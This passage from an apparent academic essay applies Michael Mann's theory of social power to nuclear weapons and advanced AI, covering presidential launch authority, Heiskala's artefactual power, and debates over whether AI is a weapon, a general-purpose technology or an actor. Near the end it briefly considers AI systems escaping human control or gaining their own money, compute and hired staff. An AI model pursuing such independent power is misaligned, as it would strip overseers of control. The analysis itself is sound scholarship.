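Deudney also writes that keeping a nuclear arsenal has harmed states from within by making their governments more secretive and more like monarchies. Wills, a historian, wrote a book on this subject about the American presidency, *Bomb Power* (2010). In its opening sentences, quoted in Dissent's review, *Strange Love*, he wrote that the bomb "altered our subsequent history down to its deepest constitutional roots".

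Wills traced the change to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first bombs. According to The American Scholar's review of *Bomb Power*, he saw the project as the origin of the executive powers that followed. Its secrecy set a pattern for later agencies and operations, and Congress confirmed the president's control of the bomb in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a review of the book, Powers (2010) links it to Wills's dismay that presidents had gone to war in Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf and Iraq on their own say-so.

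The rule that only the president can order a nuclear strike began partly as a check on generals. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Harry Truman told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express authority. The procedure that grew out of this rule has few steps:

- A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, known as the "football", which holds descriptions of the attack options and a means of communication.
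- The president would normally consult the defence secretary and senior commanders, if time allowed. He does not need their agreement.
- He chooses an option and proves who he is with a code from a card that he keeps with him.
- Officers at a command centre check the code and send an encrypted order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. The crews confirm that the order is genuine, and the land-based missiles can leave within minutes.

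An officer may refuse a clearly illegal order to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has a formal veto. The London Review of Books' review of *Bomb Power* quotes Dick Cheney, who said in 2008, as vice president, that the president "doesn't have to check with anybody", including Congress and the courts. In November 2017, during a crisis with North Korea, a committee of Congress considered limits on this power for the first time in over forty years. Some members had proposed requiring a declaration of war by Congress before a president could use nuclear weapons first. *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, a law review article, reports that the committee agreed on nothing and the rule did not change.

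Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, made a broader claim than Wills. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argued that a country in which one leader can decide to kill millions is a monarchy, whatever its constitution says. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she used the term "out-of-ratio weapons" for weapons that let one person or a small group kill millions and are therefore monarchical by nature. She relied on Article I of the United States Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war, and on the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War. She read the Second Amendment as spreading responsibility for the nation's weapons across the adult population. Soldiers in a mass army could refuse to fight, but a nuclear strike needs very few people.

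Critics doubted that the bomb had caused all this by itself. Westbrook (2010), in *Arming the president*, thought it could not fully explain the national security state, the large and secretive apparatus of defence and intelligence that the United States built after 1945. The rivalry with the Soviet Union would probably have produced much of it anyway. Rule by one person in a crisis is also much older than the bomb. *Bomb Control*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, replied to Scarry that the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies and that early modern thinkers let rulers act alone to save the state.

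One-person control is also a choice. Perkovich (2010), in a review of *Bomb Power*, thought the end of the Cold War should allow a more deliberative process that kept deterrence without leaving the weapons to the executive alone. India's published doctrine gives the decision to a council under the prime minister. The usual argument for a single decision-maker is speed, since a missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. But that argument applies to responding to an attack, and a president considering a first strike would often have time to ask Congress.

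Thompson drew the opposite conclusion from the same short warning time. He expected a small group of military technicians to make the decision, because no president could be consulted fast enough. He cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent, saying that American naval commanders had forced Soviet submarines to the surface without the president's knowledge. But in Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), the defence secretary told President Kennedy beforehand that the navy would use small depth charges if a submarine refused to surface. Thompson's general worry was better founded, because the president's practical control has been less clear than his legal control. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

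### How the arguments fare on Mann's tests

Scarry and Wills are furthest from describing a new source of power. A president holds a political office and commands an army, and the bomb let him do more with both. In Mann's terms this is a change in distributive power, since one official gained at the expense of Congress and citizens. The change is very large, but orders to use the bomb still travel down a military chain of command, and no new network of people appears. If anything, the bomb tied military power more tightly to the head of government, which fits Poggi's view that military and political power belong together.

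Deudney makes the best case that nuclear weapons cannot be reduced to Mann's sources of power, because he adds blocked sunlight to the physical facts that those sources leave out. But such facts, like the Black Death, do not organise people. The union he proposes would organise people, with members and inspectors in many countries, but nobody has built it, and it would look like political power on a larger scale.

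His claim about protection is also a weaker objection to Mann than to other theorists. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, justified the state by the safety it gives its subjects, so by his reasoning a state that cannot protect them is hard to justify. Mann requires only that a government regulate its territory, which West Germany's did while relying on American missiles.

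Thompson's argument comes closest, because he alone described an organisation with a momentum of its own. He called the weapons complex a "distinctive organization of production", which is nearly the wording of Mann's first test. The growth of arsenals in the calm 1970s is also evidence of a separate logic of development, although the reversal after 1987 weakens it. But the complex ran on command, secrecy and discipline, which armies already used, and Thompson called it militarist in character. Mann's sources of power are means people use to reach their goals, and exterminism served nobody's goal. The American and Soviet complexes also never joined into one network.

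Thompson also spread exterminism across the economy, politics and ideology and gave it a base in the weapons system. Those are Mann's four sources of social power, with military power as the most important. *The Experience of War and the Making of a Historian* (Hyslop, 2016) argues that Thompson's understanding of military power was close to Mann's, and this helps to explain why Thompson needed a new word while Mann, who already counted military power as a separate source, did not. The Marxism that Thompson was arguing with treated weapons as instruments of a ruling class, so it had no category for the idea that weapons had begun to drive politics.

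## The case for counting technology itself as a source of power

Mann's model includes armies, businesses, churches and states but leaves out machines. Two sociologists who otherwise admire the model think this is a gap. Ralph Schroeder would count science and technology as a source of power in their own right, and Risto Heiskala would count everything that people have made. Both developed their proposals between about 2007 and 2017, before the current generation of AI, so neither had AI in mind.

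### Science with a dynamic of its own

In the 2006 collection of essays on Mann, the American sociologist Jack Goldstone complained that scientific knowledge was missing from Mann's account of the rise of the West. Schroeder repeated the complaint in 2016 but accepted part of Mann's defence. Mann distrusts explanations in which ideas change society with no organisation behind them, and Schroeder thinks this distrust keeps sociologists from mistaking passing cultural moods for large changes. But the defence doesn't really cover science, which is organised through laboratories, universities and journals.

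Schroeder's own list consists of science, market capitalism and the state. Heiskala (2015), in *Michael Mannin maailmanhistoria ja vallan muodot* (Michael Mann's world history and the forms of power), summarises his reasoning that science increased what people could do so much through the industrial revolutions that it deserves to count as a separate structure of modern society. Schroeder (2016), in *Mann's globalizations and their limits*, calls it "technoscientific culture" and describes it as autonomous in relation to nature. He seems to mean that research changes what people can do with nature at its own pace, and does not simply carry out tasks that businesses and governments set.

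Schroeder also disagrees with Mann about how the sources of power affect each other. Mann treats them as "orthogonal", meaning that none directly causes what happens in another. Schroeder sees indirect causal links between cultural, economic and political change. The difference matters for technology because a laboratory result often leads to a product or weapon years later. Schroeder can describe this as one source of power acting on another, whereas Mann has to treat it as part of the history of industry or armies.

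The discovery of nuclear fission supports Schroeder up to a point. In Berlin at the end of 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany that summer, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. Within weeks of the first publication, laboratories in several countries confirmed the result. No government had ordered the work, and the scientists' questions came from earlier experiments. Their network crossed state borders, and the news travelled freely to countries that would soon be at war with Germany. But in 1940 American physicists began to hold back papers on fission, and governments soon took over the research.

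### Heiskala's six sources

Heiskala thought science was too narrow a candidate. His "artefactual power" covers science as an institution, along with tools, technologies, other manufactured things and all infrastructure. He set out the idea in English in *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (2016), which expands Mann's IEMP model into the NACEMP model of natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political power.

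Natural power comes from the human body and from the earth. Humans share certain abilities and limits, and some places suit farming better than others. The first civilisations grew up mostly in river valleys, where farmers could irrigate their fields. Crops and farming methods also spread more easily across Eurasia, much of which lies at similar latitudes, than along the north–south length of Africa or the Americas. These differences favour some groups over others without anyone planning it.

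Cultural power is a wider version of Mann's ideological power. Mann looks for a group, such as priests or teachers, that carries an ideology. Heiskala argues that modern media spread messages so efficiently that no group controls their combined effect, and that ways of classifying the world can therefore have some influence apart from the people who pass them on.

Heiskala's argument for artefactual power begins with Mann's own books. He thinks the first volume excited readers partly because it connected new technology with new ways of organising people. Mann traces the shift of European power from the Mediterranean to the north partly to a new kind of plough, which teams of oxen or horses could pull through the deep, rain-fed soils of central and northern Europe. Harvests improved, and more people could do work other than farming. Mann also explains how 100 Spanish foot soldiers and 60 horsemen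 could defeat the Inca empire: they had ships, navigation, horses, and better weapons and military organisation. Heiskala adds European diseases, which Mann leaves out and which would count as natural power. Heiskala says Mann largely lost sight of technology in the later volumes.

Heiskala's other reason is the environmental crisis. Mann regards it as the greatest challenge of the age, but all four of his sources of power are relations between people. Heiskala concludes that explaining the crisis, or finding a way out of it, also requires concepts for nature and machines. This does not quite show that technology is a source of power. An explanation of climate change must mention coal and carbon dioxide, but that does not make them sources of power.

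### What Heiskala takes from Latour

The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop actor-network theory, which studies people and things as parts of the same networks. One of his best-known examples is the speed bump, which makes drivers slow down as they would for a police officer, even when no officer is there. In Latour's view, a sociologist who ignores the speed bump misses part of why drivers behave as they do.

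Heiskala complains of the literary tricks and careless posing in this kind of writing, but thinks it is right to look beyond social causes. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, taught that social facts should have only social explanations, and Weber likewise limited sociology to social action. Heiskala wants to drop this rule and revive Marx's historical materialism in a new form, with the technology of production and other material things again playing a central part in explaining how societies change.

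In *Pitäisikö yhteiskuntatieteet avata?* (Should the social sciences be opened up?), an article based on his 2017 talk, Heiskala widened the model further. He broadened military power into violence-related power, to include gangs and domestic violence, and extended political power beyond states. He now described natural and artefactual power as non-social sources.

| Author | Sources of power | Where technology belongs |
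|---|---|---|
| Mann | Ideological, economic, military, political | With whichever source uses it |
| Schroeder | Science, market capitalism, the state | With science |
| Heiskala, 2015–2016 | Natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military, political | In a source of its own |
| Heiskala, from 2017 | Natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, violence-related, political | In a source of its own |

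### Roads, walls and contraceptives

Mann left out science because scientists hold little distributive power, or power over others, so Heiskala has to show that artefacts give some people this power. He cites main roads and the internet, which bring large advantages to people who have cars and computers and push others to the margins. He also cites the Berlin Wall, which kept East Germans in, and the barriers on the southern border of the United States, which keep many Mexicans out.

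The Berlin Wall is a poor example of technology as a source of power. It worked because armed guards had orders to stop people from crossing, by shooting if necessary. The wall was still intact on the night of 9 November 1989, when the guards gave way to the crowds and opened the gates. It had held people back mostly through the East German state's readiness to use force, which Mann's list already covers.

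Roads are a better example. If planners build a suburb that people can only reach by car, families without cars lose out every day without anyone giving an order. The effect may last long after the planners have retired. Mann could call this economic power, since the families cannot afford a car. But an equally poor family in a compact old town loses much less, so the layout of the roads causes part of the suburban families' disadvantage.

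Heiskala also expected Mann to ask who organises artefactual power. Priests, teachers and journalists organise ideological power, but most engineers work for somebody else. Heiskala answers that artefacts have many unintended effects, which combine in ways nobody controls. He concludes that artefacts have some power independent of the people who use them.

Heiskala is right about the unintended effects. Coal-fired power stations warm the planet, though nobody built them to do that. But having an effect is not the same as having power in Mann's sense. If every large effect counted, the Black Death would be a source of power too. Heiskala accepts a much broader concept and notes that people already talk about "electric power", where the word has a different meaning. Electric power is the rate at which a current delivers energy, and it doesn't give anyone authority over other people.

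Heiskala might have done better to use Mann's notion of diffused power, which works without anyone giving orders, as the price of wheat does. But that price reaches farmers through a market, which is a network of people buying and selling. A road isn't such a network, even though it can connect people.

Artefacts seem hardest to leave out in the case of gender. Critics had accused Mann of neglecting gender in his first two volumes. Heiskala thinks he handled it well in the last two, but in spite of his concepts. Where people are poor, die young and have many children, biological differences between men and women limit how far their roles can change. Political and economic changes have loosened those limits, but only with the help of contraceptives and infant formula. This is convincing as history, but it does not show that contraceptives work independently of the other sources of power. In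 Ireland, for example, which banned their sale until 1979, law and the Catholic Church strongly influenced how much the new technology could change.

In his 2017 talk, Heiskala linked writing to the rise of the world religions, and printing to the Reformation, capitalism and modern states. He then suggested that social media had produced Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the rise of the populist Finns Party, but immediately added that a medium's effect depends on the other forms of power. The qualification is needed because populists could do well without social media, as Jean-Marie Le Pen did when he reached the second round of the French presidential election in 2002, before Facebook existed.

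### What Mann conceded and what he refused

Mann had answered the argument about science before the 2016 collection appeared. Heiskala reports that Mann conceded that science and its effects had been important enough to deserve more attention than he had given them, especially during the second industrial revolution, the decades around 1900 when the chemical and electrical industries grew rapidly. Mann also granted that science has emergent properties, meaning that it adds something of its own to what groups can achieve together.

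He still refused to call it a source of power. He argued that scientists try to produce knowledge, seldom try to command people, and serve those who already hold other kinds of power.

The scientists who built the bomb bear him out, because they understood it best but had almost no say in its use. In July 1945, seventy of them at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

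Scientists have sometimes had more influence than that. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, after researchers showed that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. The researchers got governments to do something they would not otherwise have done, which looks like power by Mann's own definition. Priests mostly persuade people too, and Mann counts their churches as holders of power. Mann could answer that the binding rules came from governments. Climate scientists have warned of a larger danger for decades with much less success, which suggests scientific advice takes effect mainly when people with other kinds of power are willing to act on it.

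Mann discussed both proposals in his 2016 reply but kept his four sources. The index of *Global Powers*, which Schroeder edited, lists Mann's discussions of technology as a power source and of artefactual and natural power. It also places his remarks on science and technology under collective power, the heading he had used in 2012. Mann objected to explaining history by the economy alone or by ideas alone, and presumably he would have objected to explaining it by technology alone.

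Mann's 2006 reply to critics helps explain why artefacts do not qualify as sources of power. In it, he contrasted his sources, which are networks of people, with the resources that individuals hold in the theory of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Cars and computers are such resources, so Heiskala's example of the advantages they bring belongs to the kind of theory that Mann had already set aside.

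Mann also accounts for roads and telephones through his concept of infrastructural power. In his 1984 essay on the state, he distinguished this power, a state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout its territory, from despotic power, which lets rulers act without consulting anyone. Infrastructural power depends on techniques such as literacy, coinage and fast communication. Modern democracies have little despotic power, but their ability to tax almost everyone's income at source gives them a great deal of infrastructural power. Mann can therefore treat technology as very important without counting it as a separate source of power.

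Mann's position is consistent, but it depends heavily on defining sources of power as networks of people. Under that definition, artefacts cannot be sources, however much they change history. Heiskala objects that the definition leads historians to overlook things that matter, and Mann's admission that he had paid too little attention to science suggests that it did. Still, the two disagree less than their different lists of sources imply, because Heiskala says that the four sources work perfectly well for many purposes and offers NACEMP as an additional tool for cases where it does better.

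### The bomb and AI on the three lists

Heiskala's worked examples in 2015 were gender and the environment, but nuclear weapons fit his model easily. Warheads, and the reactors and missiles that go with them, are artefacts. Natural power covers the sunlight that smoke from burning cities might block. The NACEMP model therefore includes the physical facts that Mann's four sources leave out, while the armies and governments in charge of the weapons remain under military and political power.

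Heiskala's doubts about nuclear disarmament also fit the idea that artefacts have a momentum of their own. He considers five attempts to avert a disaster: the two world wars, the depression of the 1930s, the recession that began in 2007 and mutually assured destruction. Mann found some hope in the last, because Reagan and Gorbachev had reached an agreement. Heiskala points out that only two countries had to agree, that enough warheads remain to destroy humanity, and that the technology has spread widely. People will still know how to make warheads after a treaty has removed them.

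Advanced AI would also count as artefactual power, like ploughs, contraceptives and the bomb, and so would the chips and data centres it runs on and the research behind it. Artefactual power is as old as stone tools, so neither the bomb nor AI would be a new source of power, and Heiskala's model gives no reason to treat AI as special. A historian using the model could still find that AI changed society far more than the bomb did, but would have to show this by studying how each technology combined with the other five sources.

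Schroeder's list gives a slightly different result because it counts science as a source of power and has no separate entry for military power. Both the bomb and AI are products of science. The bomb belongs to science and the state together, while AI belongs mainly to science and market capitalism, since private companies have developed most of the leading systems. AI differs in kind from the bomb in that it may be able to carry out research. If it speeds up discovery, it affects science itself as well as drawing on it. However, telescopes and earlier computers also did this to a smaller degree, and nobody proposed counting them separately.

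Neither nuclear weapons nor AI belongs on Mann's list of sources of social power merely because it is powerful or useful. He would count AI as economic power when a company sells it, as military power when an army fights with it and as political power when a government uses it to regulate people. AI could be a fifth source only if it were a way of organising people, with its own network, that passed the four tests.

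Science has its own networks and, to a fair extent, its own logic of development, but Mann still left it out of his four sources of power because scientists rarely direct other people. AI might therefore also have to give someone distributive power that those four sources do not already explain. The power a company gains by owning an AI system is economic. Neither Schroeder's proposal nor Heiskala's deals with the harder case, in which the system itself directs people.

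## Three ways to classify advanced AI by comparison with the bomb

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually ask who should control it, and rarely ask whether it is a source of power in Mann's sense. Their answers about control depend on which of three kinds of thing they take AI to be. Some treat it as a strategic weapon that governments will take over, as they took over the bomb. Others compare it to electricity or the industrial revolution, which strengthened many kinds of organisation. A few think that some AI systems now hold power themselves.

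Of the works discussed here, only *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) engages with Mann, citing his first volume for its list of the forms that power takes. The other writers were arguing about regulation, military contracts or the pace of economic change. Their places in Mann's scheme are inferences from those arguments, and the writers might not accept them.

### AI as a strategic weapon

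Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst, gave a short version of the weapon view in March 2026, during a dispute over limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Ben Thompson asked what would follow if he was right. Gruber (2026) reproduced the core of the essay, which has four steps:

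- International law depends on power.
- A few capabilities limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
- If AI reaches that level, a company that builds it and sets conditions for the armed forces is creating a "power base" that could rival them.
- The company must then leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy it or remove its head.

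Ben Thompson granted that current models do not yet rival the American military, so his argument depends on where AI is heading. Readers disagreed about what he was recommending. Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge, called the argument a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against letting the heads of defence contractors set policy. Ben Thompson told TBPN, an online talk show, that he had been predicting what governments would do and regretted not making that clear. He said that if AI could become a "source of power", in the everyday sense of the phrase, governments would treat it as one.

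Ben Thompson's prediction rests on the view that laws hold only while people agree to follow them, and that power belongs to whoever can successfully inflict violence. He said he ultimately pays his taxes because someone with a gun would come to his house if he didn't. Poggi argued much the same about political power. In Mann's theory, however, no source of power is decisive in every period, and the West German and Japanese governments ruled for decades under the protection of weapons they didn't control. A state could therefore lose control of a decisive military technology and still govern. But Thompson's prediction requires only that governments try hard to avoid this, and the history of the bomb supports that claim.

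Ben Thompson also described two ways in which the comparison with the bomb fails. Governments can track fissile material and spot a new enrichment plant, but software is much harder to monitor. And the American government built the bomb itself, while private companies are building AI for many customers. Thompson compared these companies with Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce decided to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it. Government work guaranteed orders, but the volume was small and the government would take the intellectual property. AI companies have even more reason to prefer the wider market, because the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year and government contracts bring in only a few billion. Thompson expected more clashes between the government and AI companies because the government is a small customer but controls an army.

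Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, applied similar reasoning to rival states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reject comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because these leave out the danger to national security. They prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have peaceful uses and can cause mass destruction.

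A state that built superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it against its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state might wreck another's infrastructure by cyberattack while both sides' nuclear deterrents stayed intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape deterrence, perhaps by finding its enemy's submarines or shooting down the missiles fired in reply. In Mann's terms, a strategic monopoly would let one great power regain the usable military power that the bomb took away.

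Either outcome threatens rivals, so they have reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A rival could secretly degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate and put data centres far from cities.

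MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction lets both sides keep their arsenals but deters them from using the weapons, whereas MAIM would stop a state from acquiring the capability at all. It is closer to a preventive attack on a nuclear programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention two such proposals. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. A state that relied on MAIM would also have to judge when a rival's ordinary AI project had become dangerous, without a sign as clear as a nuclear test.

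*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further problems. Sabotage would probably slow AI down without stopping it for good, and threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also argues in favor of deterrence that it would slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up.

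Hendrycks and colleagues see AI as more than a weapon. They expect advanced chips to become the "currency" of economic power, because whoever owns the chips can run AI workers on them and so turn capital into labour. They also describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention, which the bomb never was. So the nuclear comparison fits their view of how dangerous AI is better than their view of what it does. They belong with Ben Thompson because both assume that governments will decide who may have the most powerful systems. If they do, AI will become part of military and political power, as the bomb did, and the state will also direct a good deal of economic power.

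### AI as electricity or industrialisation

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. If AI is one, it will strengthen people who hold any of Mann's four kinds of power without becoming a source of power itself. Heiskala would count it as artefactual power.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the policy researcher Lauren Kahn criticised proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported such an agency.

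Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear materials to countries that want energy and withhold them from countries that want bombs. This works only while the members control something others cannot get elsewhere, as they do with plutonium and enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn see nothing equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them, competitors can learn to make them, and better algorithms get more out of weaker chips. Anyone can also copy a trained model, because it is software. On this argument, export controls can delay the spread of advanced AI but cannot prevent it.

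Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the two technologies give their owners different kinds of advantage. Even one crude warhead changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI is more like the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well it performs. The contrast holds up fairly well, since extra warheads did little to help the superpowers achieve their aims. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create a similar threshold if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues were planning for that case, so the two groups disagree partly because they are discussing different technologies.

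Dwarkesh Patel replied to Ben Thompson in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He had earlier rejected a similar argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that leaving superintelligence to a start-up would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, because a bomb does one thing and AI has thousands of uses in every sector. The industrial revolution also changed world history, so by Ben Thompson's logic a government could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer who refused to comply. Free societies did not do this. When industry led to aerial bombing, chemical weapons and the bomb itself, governments made rules for those weapons without taking control of everything else. Patel wants the same approach to AI, with bans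 on specific destructive uses and laws that stop governments from using it for mass surveillance.

This history oversimplifies what happened in wartime. In both world wars, democratic governments told factories what to make. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so, which supports Dwarkesh Patel's case. But Congress had already passed the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Industrial democracies have usually found some arrangement between leaving a company alone and destroying it.

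Dwarkesh Patel's other argument is that several companies can build leading AI systems, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another. He concedes that if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, that entity should not be a private company. He and Ben Thompson therefore disagree largely about how much competition there will be among AI companies.

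He expects AI to strengthen some more than others, because it gives people more leverage on whatever assets and authority they already have, and governments start with a monopoly of violence. Artillery gave early modern kings a similar advantage.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people and organisations can keep control of AI, and that its effects will spread only as fast as organisations change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

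Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building a product that uses it, and getting people to adopt the product. Electricity brought factories little extra productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take decades as well. One survey they cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

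Some work has changed much faster since then. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), AI was by then writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei sells such systems, and AI companies are probably the easiest place to introduce them, but the change was still far quicker than the spread of electric motors.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, and that the effects might be gradual only at first. The objection is sound, and it applies even more to Mann's question, because speed tells us little about whether something is a source of power. Capitalism, for example, took centuries to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control matters more here. They treat AI as a tool and reject the idea that it is an agent in shaping its own future. If they are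 right, AI can't be an independent centre of power, however quickly it spreads.

Amodei uses both comparisons. He expects AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and as the industrial revolution reshaped economic life. For now he would regulate it like aircraft, with mandatory tests and a government power to block unsafe models. But he thinks the strongest systems may come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon. If he is right, Dwarkesh Patel's description could fit AI better today and Ben Thompson's could fit it better in a few years.

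### AI as an actor in its own right

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI is not always a tool. They start from a model of society with three actors (People, the State and Enterprises) and add certain AI systems as a fourth. They call this fourth actor the "Digital Gorilla", after the proverbial 800-pound gorilla that everyone else has to work around.

They set three conditions for something to count as an actor. Others must plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and be unable to bypass or override it easily. They argue that when a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system has flagged it, the bank is responding to another actor's decision. The same goes for hiring managers who see only the candidates that a screening program lets through.

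Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe this claim as "functional, not ontological", and do not attribute consciousness or personhood to AI. They propose treating some AI systems as actors because it is practical, just as courts and officials came to treat companies as actors without supposing that a company has a mind. They would not extend this to markets, which influence everyone in them but emerge from many people's choices and make no decisions of their own. An AI system, by contrast, has identifiable boundaries and produces particular outputs.

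The three conditions alone would also cover a traffic light, an object that directs people, like Latour's speed bump. It has clear boundaries, drivers treat a red signal as an instruction, and they cannot override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues can exclude it because they also list four qualities of AI actors. Such actors combine information from very large numbers of people, have value judgements built into them, work in ways that even their designers cannot fully follow, and become so central to an institution that removing them is disruptive.

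Some of their own examples do badly by these standards. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to help award A-level grades. The algorithm, a statistical formula, marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and ministers abandoned it within days of the results after a public outcry. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or prospects, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Such programs can do serious harm, but Mann could describe them as ordinary administration. The case for treating AI as an independent actor is stronger for recent agents, which can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

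Adding an actor is also different from adding a source of power. The medieval Church was an actor, and ideological power was the main kind of power it held. The five kinds of power in *The Digital Gorilla* largely match Mann's four:

| Mann's source | Nearest kind in *The Digital Gorilla* | How AI might exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Epistemic (control of information) and narrative (influence over how people interpret it) | Selecting what people see, producing media |
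| Economic | Economic | Directing resources, buying without a person's approval |
| Military | Physical | Robots, control of machinery |
| Political | Authoritative (command that people accept as legitimate) | Making decisions that officials have delegated |

The match with Mann's four sources is approximate. Physical power, for instance, includes the police, whom Mann would normally count under political power. But in this scheme, AI is another holder of kinds of power that already existed, most visibly epistemic and narrative power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to change how lawyers and officials regulate AI, and their argument does not require a fifth source of social power.

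They also describe AI's legitimacy as wholly derived from the people and institutions that rely on the system. A government that loses public trust can hold hearings and change its policies, but an AI system needs people outside it to repair trust. This seems to count against treating AI as an independent power, although Mann does not reduce economic power to political power just because companies depend on states for their legal existence. Companies, however, have income, property and members who want them to survive, whereas AI systems usually depend on their operators for these. A system that obtained its own money and computing power, and then hired people, would fit Mann's idea of a power holder much better. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss systems that escape human control, but as a danger for governments to prevent.

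### Breadth, holders and state monopoly

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and it gives three points on which to compare AI with the bomb. The first is whether AI's many civilian uses matter more than its military value, on which Dwarkesh Patel and Ben Thompson differ. The second is how many organisations can have the technology. Horowitz and Kahn's argument about chips and Patel's concession about a single dominant builder both concern this point. The third is whether the state is willing and able to take control, as Thompson's conclusion requires.

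| | AI as a strategic weapon | AI as industrialisation | AI as an actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | Many uses, but military value is decisive | Thousands of uses, few of them military | Part of decisions in many institutions |
| Holders | A few states, or companies that answer to them | Many competing companies and their customers | People, states, companies and the systems themselves |
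| State monopoly over AI | Governments will insist on control | Unnecessary, and hard to keep | One of several powers that should check each other |

The bomb had few uses, few countries could build it, and states kept it to themselves. These three features do not have to go together, though the nuclear analogy can make it seem that they do. Rifles have few uses but hundreds of millions of owners. GPS helps farmers steer tractors and banks time their transactions, yet the United States Space Force operates it. AI could become as widely useful as electricity and still end up under the control of one government.

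No combination of answers would automatically make AI a source of power. Alphabetic writing spread widely and escaped state control, but it remained a technique that other organisations used. The three points mostly help identify which of Mann's four sources AI strengthens and who gains from it. The four tests are needed to determine whether it also produces a new way of organising people.

"State monopoly" can mean a state's exclusive control of a technology or its exclusive control of the legitimate use of force. Dwarkesh Patel expects that states will not have exclusive control of AI, but will keep their monopoly on force and use AI to strengthen it. Ben Thompson warns that a company with powerful enough AI would threaten the monopoly on force as well. Even Patel says he would have refused Anthropic's terms if he had been defence secretary, because a military cannot let a company switch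 off technology that its operations rely on.

A government whose army depended on a company would have a private protector, unlike West Germany, which relied on another state. The Cold War offers no example of this, but Renaissance Italy does. Its cities hired private captains and their troops, and in 1450 one of these captains, Francesco Sforza, made himself duke of Milan.

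## How widely each technology can be used

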